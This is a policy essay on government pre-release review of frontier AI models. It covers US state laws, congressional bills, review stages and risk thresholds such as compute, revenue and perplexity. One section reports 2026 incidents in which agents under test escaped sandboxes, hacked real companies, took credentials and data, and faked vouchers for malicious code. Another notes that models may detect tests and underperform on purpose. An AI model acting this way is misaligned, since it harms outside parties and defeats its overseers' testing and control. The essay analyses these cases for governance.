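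| Law | Start | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

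These laws mostly produce information, as Casper and colleagues recommend when the risks are uncertain. They do not require a developer to get a state's permission before releasing a model. Only California's was in force when Anthropic announced Mythos, and it did not require the government to test the model. The Illinois audits will check how a company manages risk in general, so an audit could come months before or after a particular release.

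### OpenAI's changing view of prior approval

OpenAI has changed its position on whether a government should approve AI models. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration for a voluntary arrangement that would also free developers from state AI laws. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

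OpenAI's present view lies between these. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June order, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it adequately and, once it has enough expertise, require it to test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would still decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

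Under this plan, the capacity to test models must come before the power to require tests. This is sensible, because compulsory tests by people who can't do them well would delay models and give the public unfounded reassurance. The plan would also make the centre's findings public again.

But under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even if the cause was too few staff or computers. A Congress that disliked the compulsory review could therefore weaken it without changing the law, by underfunding CAISI. Congress eventually abandoned similar rules on missed deadlines for drugs and chemicals.

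Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a plan closer to what Altman had suggested in 2023. It would let the government block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release, much as the FAA can with aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two plans and points out that most of what OpenAI's needs, including standards and qualified assessors, does not exist yet. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI was ready, developers would temporarily face less oversight than they do now.

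In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require "gates" that test before release whether a model behaves as intended. The Next Web comments that a rich developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mostly burden smaller rivals. In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026).

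Commercial interest and a change of president may each explain some of these changes. The technology also changed a great deal in three years, and a company that never revised its view would be no more trustworthy than one that did. Still, a developer's support for review can disappear within two years, so a review arrangement that depends on developers' consent is weaker than it looks while they agree with it.

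### What Congress might do

In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill on AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have examined the largest developers every six months, and developers would have had to disclose what risks they had assessed before each release. The bill would not have required companies to follow their auditors' advice. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and, for those three years, suspended state laws on how companies build models. The audits and the suspension would then have ended unless Congress renewed them, which is one way to make an early law easier to undo.

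The draft was later split into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, kept the audits and incident reports and added an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, still calls it mainly a bill about visibility. By mid-September, none of the bills that cleared committee that summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

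Support for a government power to block AI models grew quickly that autumn. In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to appeal to a federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Within three weeks, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

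On 10 November two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models for up to 30 days, with a possible 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing its model. As in OpenAI's plan, the developer could go ahead if the review was late.

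By early December, Congress had three more bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them. It would put government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a project. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, more than two years after Anthropic announced Mythos.

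Even that is optimistic, because Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and could veto the bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

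### Did the government act in time?

People who favour waiting can argue that these events support their view. From 2023 to early 2026 the United States spent a few million dollars a year on a body that blocked nothing, and models improved rapidly without a compulsory review slowing them. When a realistic risk appeared, the president signed an order within about eight weeks, and there was a framework within four months. Developers cooperated without a new law. They can add that a licensing system designed in 2023 might have tested for the wrong dangers and would have delayed dozens of harmless models.

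The same dates can also be read another way. The first decision to hold Mythos back came from the company that made it. The government's response relied on testing agreements from 2024. When officials did exercise their power, they used export controls and private requests. They worked with a testing centre that had lost two directors in three months and whose advice nobody had to follow.

The second reading fits the record better on one point: a government that had truly waited would have had no testers in April 2026. The record is weaker evidence that the reviewer should have had a veto from the start. Three years of a veto over models that posed no severe risk would have had drawbacks, and nobody knows whether a reviewer with that power would have handled Mythos any better. The clearest failure was that neither Congress nor the White House gave the centre a secure legal basis or enough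 money in the years after it was set up.

The government could provide better evidence by publishing, for each model it tests, what the testers found and what the developer changed before release. If developers regularly fixed serious faults within the 30 days, a voluntary review would look adequate. If the findings changed nothing, or arrived after the partners had the model, the speed of the June order would matter little.

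Whether the government and Anthropic together acted in time also depends on how long Mythos's abilities stayed rare. They did if owners of hospitals and power grids fixed most of the flaws Mythos found before attackers had a model of similar skill. If free models caught up first, their response came too late, even though eight weeks is fast for a government.

The hardest case for this arrangement would be one where testers find a serious danger and the developer, perhaps with a rival a few weeks behind, wants to release the model anyway. That has not happened yet. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, and Anthropic held back Mythos before anyone asked.

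## Does review before public release come early enough?

A developer can have a working AI model for months before the public can use it. During that time, the company tests the model and uses it to write software and perhaps to build its successor. Thieves may also try to copy it. A review just before public release is early enough to deal with what customers might do with the model, but too late to prevent harm that the model itself, an employee or a thief could cause before then.

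"Before launch" has no single meaning for AI. The 30 days in the June 2026 order end on the day a developer gives a model to trusted partners. By then, the developer's own staff may have used it for weeks. If launch means the step after which a project can affect outsiders, an AI model's launch may be its first serious test.

### Agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off. AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.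 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the agents took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for some of Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user of a third service.

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of this, so a rule requiring review before public release would not have applied to it. Some of the behaviour had already appeared during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. An outside reviewer might have decided differently, though the danger is much easier to see in hindsight.

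OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

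An outside testing firm, Irregular, had provided the environment for these tests. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also got into real systems during tests it ran. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August, saying that Irregular had found no effects beyond one website's own data. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, but that Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

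Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs agents did things on the live internet that nobody had authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm but says the agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

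Nobody has reported serious lasting harm from any of these incidents. In Anthropic's records, 6 of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. The rate at AISI was about one in 12. The two rates aren't really comparable, because AISI tested under more permissive conditions and also counted less serious actions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Most of these incidents happened during the kind of test that a pre-release review relies on. Testing earlier would not remove this danger, and testing more could increase it. Someone therefore has to check the test before it runs, including what the model could access and who will monitor it. AISI concedes that it had accepted certain risks when testing weaker models and did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to monitor such tests while they run.

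### What a review at each stage could find

| Stage | What a review could examine | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans, computing power and protection against theft | What the model will turn out to be able to do |
| During training | Saved copies of the unfinished model, and early signs of bad behaviour | Abilities that appear later |
| Testing | Whether the test could affect outsiders, and what the model can do | How people will use the model afterwards |
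| Internal deployment | Who in the company uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards | Changes made after the review, and misuse by the public |
| Public release | The finished model with its safeguards | Harm done earlier, and models that the developer never releases |

Stopping an AI project costs least before training starts, just as cancelling a reactor costs least before construction starts. But there is no model to test yet, so the reviewer has to rely on a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for better forecasts before training and earlier tests for dangerous abilities.

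METR also thinks storing a powerful model could be an unacceptable risk, because someone might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A reviewer would have to check the developer's security before the model was worth stealing. People can also get access to a model without stealing a copy. A small group from a private online forum reportedly got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, the same day selected partners did. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group kept using the model regularly, though not for hacking.

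The public sees least of internal deployment, when a developer uses a model in its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give such models fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. For instance, employees may use a version that complies with any request, or let a model change the company's own code. An employee could misuse that access, and a faulty model could damage the research that goes into its successors. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face incident was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

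Internal use often has no clear starting date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was big enough for the company to report. A one-off review is poorly suited to such gradual change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes independent assessors who work inside the company with much the same access as employees and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would see far more than a tester who gets a model for a few weeks, but working closely with a company's staff may make it harder to criticise them.

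Public release is still a good time to review the safeguards that customers will encounter. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, which seems to be the longest documented period for a recent model.

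*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, warns against delaying a model's public release unless development and internal use are delayed too. Otherwise the developer can keep using its best model while outsiders have no chance to find its faults or use it to defend themselves. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public for at least four months.

### What the laws say about internal use

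The California and New York laws cover internal use, but less strictly than release. Kwon and Casper write that both laws require a developer to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others. For internal use, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments every three months. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data, so they have little way to check them. A 2025 federal bill would have banned developers from deploying a model without complying with its rules, but only once the model was available outside the company.

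Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most internal use, because the act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the matter an open question.

Some proposals would start with more disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what their in-house models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). OpenAI has promised to report incidents from every stage, including development,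 even when they harm nobody, and disclosed six more cases the same day, none with significant consequences (AFP, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). But the promise is voluntary, and the organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's models show why outsiders can't rely on finding such incidents themselves.

### Permits for germs, chemicals and pesticides

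In other industries, the state oversees some work long before a product reaches the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three fields under American law.

The strictest rules are for dangerous germs and toxins. A laboratory needs a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services just to possess Ebola virus. To get one, it has to submit plans for security, safe handling and accident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment.

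A company that wants to test a new pesticide before registering it needs an experimental use permit from the EPA. It has to submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests, including effects on the pest, other plants and animals, and the environment. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are inadequate.

The rules for new industrial chemicals are lighter at first. A company that makes only small quantities for research does not have to notify the EPA. It assesses the health risks itself, using the information it already has, and warns anyone who may come into contact with the chemical. If it wants to test the chemical with a few customers, it must first persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. Its application must state the maximum amount it will make, how many people will receive the chemical or be exposed to it, and how long the trial will last.

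These permits show that review can begin before a product goes on sale, but the state leaves much ordinary research alone. It requires permission when a substance is known to be very dangerous or when a trial will expose outsiders. A new AI model is more like a new chemical than like Ebola, because there is no official list of dangerous models. But a small quantity of a chemical can do only limited harm, while someone who steals one copy of a model can make thousands more, so limits on who can use a model and what it can access would suit AI better than limits on quantity. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set such limits, based partly on the chemical trials.

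### Would earlier review burden ordinary research?

Developers train and alter many models that they never release, and most of these probably couldn't hurt anyone. Reviewing them all would waste the reviewers' time and delay useful experiments. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can put a model to work while still developing it, so it is hard to write a law that covers internal use but exempts research.

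Earlier review would also produce more false alarms. Suppose one in 100 models ready for release is dangerous, but only one in 1,000 experimental models is. If the harm from each kind of mistake stays the same, reviewers would need evidence about ten times as strong to justify stopping an experimental model.

The usual reply is to review only the few most advanced projects. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to these projects, and would have developers act only when a model meets a stated condition, or "tripwire". *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a developer can use a new model in-house, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The wait would apply only to models that are above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete it. Training could continue during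 the wait, but staff would have to work with older models. If new generations come only weeks apart, a 90-day wait could leave staff several generations behind.

The wait before public release would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because developers could still test their models while they waited. Developers would need separate rules for running dangerous tests safely.

A rule limited to the most advanced projects would probably have covered most of the models involved in 2026, which came from some of the largest developers. Such a rule may soon become less effective. Anthropic says its models broke in using only basic techniques, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities before long.

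## What should count as a realistic risk?

If safety review covers only projects with realistic risks, someone must first decide which projects have them, and that decision is already a small safety review. If nobody is assigned to decide, the developer decides alone.

Under the definition used so far, a risk is realistic if a particular project could cause serious harm by a route that informed people find plausible. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, similarly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the routes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of its developer or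 user.

"Plausible" is the hardest word to define. One practical test is to write out the steps that would lead to harm, as the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider did for strangelets, and ask what evidence supports each one. The steps are more ordinary for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Someone has to want to make the weapon, get access to the model, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. A reviewer can look for evidence on each step.

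### A small check before the full review

Screening is the usual answer to this circularity. Every project gets a brief check, and only a few get a full review. American agencies have long screened projects for environmental effects. They exempt categories of routine decisions, write a short assessment where the effects are uncertain, and write a full impact statement only where they expect significant effects. In *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office cited an official estimate that about 95% of the agencies' environmental analyses were exemptions and less than 1% were full statements.

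Suppose developers start 1,000 projects a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A full review costs $2 million and a quick check costs $10,000. Reviewing every project in full would cost $2 billion. If every project instead gets a quick check, and the check flags nine of the dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones, about 59 projects need a full review. The total cost would be $128 million, but one dangerous project would not be reviewed in full. A more cautious check that flags all ten dangerous projects and 20% of the safe ones would bring the total to about $426 million, about a fifth of the cost of reviewing everything.

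A screener should flag a risk more readily than a reviewer who can block a launch, because a false alarm during screening means the developer goes through an unnecessary review, while one at the end can keep a useful product from the public.

The developer knows the project best but benefits if the check finds nothing. One compromise is for the developer to fill in a short form, with a penalty for false answers, and for the reviewer to read it and ask questions. The reviewer would also fully review a few unflagged projects chosen at random. The form could draw on assessments that developers make anyway. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before release.

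Governments have mostly preferred thresholds that anyone can measure. Someone still has to judge what is risky, but only once, in advance, for every project. This makes decisions quicker and more predictable, but a threshold works only as well as the measured quantity tracks the danger.

| What the threshold measures | When it can trigger a review | How it fails | Who could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
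| Computing power | Before training | Better methods give the same abilities for less computing | A developer that stays just below the line |
| Revenue | Once the company has large sales | A small company can build a dangerous model | A company that puts off selling its product |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Tests are imprecise and cover only known dangers | A developer that tests half-heartedly, and perhaps the model itself |
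| Perplexity (skill at predicting text) | During training | It leaves out what a model learns later | A developer that changes its data or training method |
| Past incidents | After something has gone wrong | It comes too late for permanent harm | Anyone who can keep an incident quiet |
| Probability of harm | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Nobody can easily check the estimate | Whoever chooses the assumptions |

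### Computing power and revenue

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer with 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290.

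A developer has to plan and pay for this computing power before it has a model, so officials can learn about a large project early. No other measure in use gives as much notice. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. If software improvements cut the requirement by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

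California's line already seems too high to cover many leading models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reader replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶. California counts Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the line, but the state's reporting rules for new models apply only to those above the line.

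Lowering the line causes the opposite problem. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill that set the line at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He may be right, since more companies will pass any fixed line as computing gets cheaper. But a line high enough to exempt them could also exempt some of the most capable models. Screening would reduce the burden of a low line, because a start-up that crossed it would have to fill in a form, not go through a full review.

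Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already keep accounts. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for its heavier duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's backers raised the threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to make certain adjustments by regulation, which made a badly chosen figure harder to correct.

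A revenue threshold mainly identifies companies that can afford the paperwork. That is a fair reason to exempt small companies from quarterly reports, but a company's revenue has little to do with whether its model is dangerous. The threshold also takes effect late, because California counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales jump from $400 million to $4 billion would face no heavier duties until the following January.

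Other Californian proposals measured size differently. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some altered versions of existing models only if the alteration cost more than $10 million. That would have left out cheap changes, such as removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The criteria in a proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, include a company's market value, spending and number of AI staff, but there is also a requirement about what the company's systems can do.

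Any threshold for what counts as a realistic risk will be wrong for some projects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary. It recommends that governments be able to change the number at which a threshold is set, and also to replace the measure it uses when that measure stops working.

### Measured capability and "if-then" commitments

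Testing what a model can do comes closer to measuring the danger itself. Many AI companies' safety frameworks do this through "if-then" commitments, which Holden Karnofsky set out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would first have to make sure that customers couldn't get that help from it.

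People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on an if-then commitment. If the ability never appears, the commitment requires little beyond the testing. The "if" condition must also be met somewhat before the danger arrives, because a developer tests only occasionally. If an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six, the ability can nearly triple between tests.

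Measurements of an AI model's abilities can be very imprecise. METR looks for the longest software tasks a model can complete, judging length by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a company had promised extra safeguards for models that reached 24 hours, nobody could have told whether the promise applied.

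A rule for when to start safety review has to say what happens when a test result is unclear. In 2025, some companies added safeguards because they could not rule out a biological danger. With the same evidence, a company that waited for proof that the ability existed would have acted later. The company usually writes the commitment, runs the test and interprets the result, and it can rewrite the commitment afterwards. It can also get a low score by testing with little effort, for instance by giving the model few attempts or poor tools.

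In the US government's voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", officials test the models, and their hacking test is classified. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on the test. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it normally can for a federal standard.

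Bengio and colleagues describe models' growing ability to tell a test from real use, which also makes it harder to judge which risks are realistic. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found less misbehaviour in its larger recent models, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the company cautions that the models' greater awareness of tests makes these results harder to compare.

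A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so a high score on a hacking test is still evidence that it can hack. A low score, or good behaviour, is weaker evidence than it used to be. This matters for if-then commitments because a developer relies on those results to conclude that it doesn't have to act.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold that doesn't require anybody to know which ability will be dangerous. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next at point i, then over N pieces

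log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and a lower figure means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, that means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics.

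Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This is an if-then commitment whose condition is a level of general intelligence. It partly answers the complaint that reviewers can't prepare for an unknown danger, because they would at least know when to expect surprises.

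The proposal is still far from a working rule. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which rivals can't use as a test. A change in the test data might easily produce a gap of 0.02, which could matter a lot under such a limit.

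Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with using this one as a limit.

Pretraining scores leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. According to IT之家, GPT-4o and the later model o3 had almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a log-perplexity below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

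Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make the figure look worse without making the model weaker. If only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

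Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and he never proposed using it alone. He and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how far to rely on perplexity. OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's pretraining scores barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would have registered almost none of the progress in between. It would still have one advantage over a limit on computing power, because perplexity reflects better pretraining methods as well as bigger computers.

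Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger, but they bring back all the difficulties of testing.

### Past incidents

An accident or close call is the least speculative sign of danger. Under the American rules for private spaceflight, the FAA can restrict a design to protect the people on board only after such an incident. In AI, incidents have mostly influenced lawmakers. In November 2026, after dozens of cases of models escaping their test environments, California's government recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

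Those incidents served as a warning and did little lasting harm, but nobody can count on the next one being as mild. An incident threshold also works only if someone notices and reports the incident, and Anthropic found its own cases only when it searched old records after OpenAI's admission. Incidents are more useful for correcting other thresholds. For example, if a model below the computing threshold breaks into a company's servers, that threshold is probably in the wrong place.

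### A limit on the probability of harm

All these measures are proxies for how likely a project is to do serious harm. Some industries have a direct limit on that risk. The FAA, for example, allows no more than one expected casualty per ten thousand returns from orbit.

The most famous threshold for an acceptable risk comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later said there had been no such probability because igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, so the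 figure is poor evidence of how the project decided.

Compton's limit was also surprisingly lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. That is 70 million times the expected casualties the FAA allows for a returning capsule, even without counting the people who would never have been born. Compton had a war to win, but a probability that sounds tiny can still be far too high when everyone's life is at stake.

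For AI, the main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the probability of harm well, even if the calculation contains no mistakes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use a risk limit to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions. Suppose a government would accept one chance in 10,000 a year of a successful biological attack carried out with a model's help, and expects ten people a year to try. Each attempt could then have at most about one chance in 100,000 of success, and testers would look for the capability score that corresponds to that chance. If 100 people might try, each attempt could have only one chance in a million. The final limit is no more reliable than the guess about how many people would try, but the calculation lets others see that guess and dispute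 it.

A threshold also needs a rule about how much evidence is enough. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for instance by tightening safety standards when early test results show a dangerous ability. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which does more good early, when little is known about the disease, than after it has spread. If harm doubles every week, it grows to 64 times its size during a six-week wait for final results, while keeping a precaution in place for six extra weeks is only about six times as burdensome as keeping it for one.

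This reasoning applies to harm that spreads, as a computer worm does, but it is much weaker for harm that grows slowly or stays in one place. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. Early action can also have greater drawbacks than they suggest if it keeps a valuable product off the market. Early evidence more easily justifies starting a full review than blocking a launch.

### One project under every threshold

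A hypothetical start-up with annual revenue of $40 million trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, including extra training in biology, and plans to sell it to drug companies. The model is mediocre at hacking, has a log-perplexity of 0.85 and has caused no incidents.

The company runs a trial in which novices try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. They complete 20% of the steps without the model and 45% with it, give or take 12 points. The company has promised extra safeguards if novices complete 50% of the steps with the model. Three experts put the chance that releasing the model would lead to an attack that kills 50 people at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 200.

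| Threshold | Does it call for action? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | Yes | The model used four times as many |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | No | It used 40% as many |
| New York, $500 million in revenue | No | The company earns 8% of that |
| The company's own limit of 50% | Unclear | The true figure could be 33% or 57% |
| US classified hacking test | Probably not | The model is mediocre at hacking |
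| An imagined perplexity limit of 0.70 | No | The model is still well short of it |
| Past incidents | No | There have been none |
| One expected casualty per 10,000 launches | Unclear | The experts' estimates give half the limit, 50 times the limit and 2,500 times the limit |

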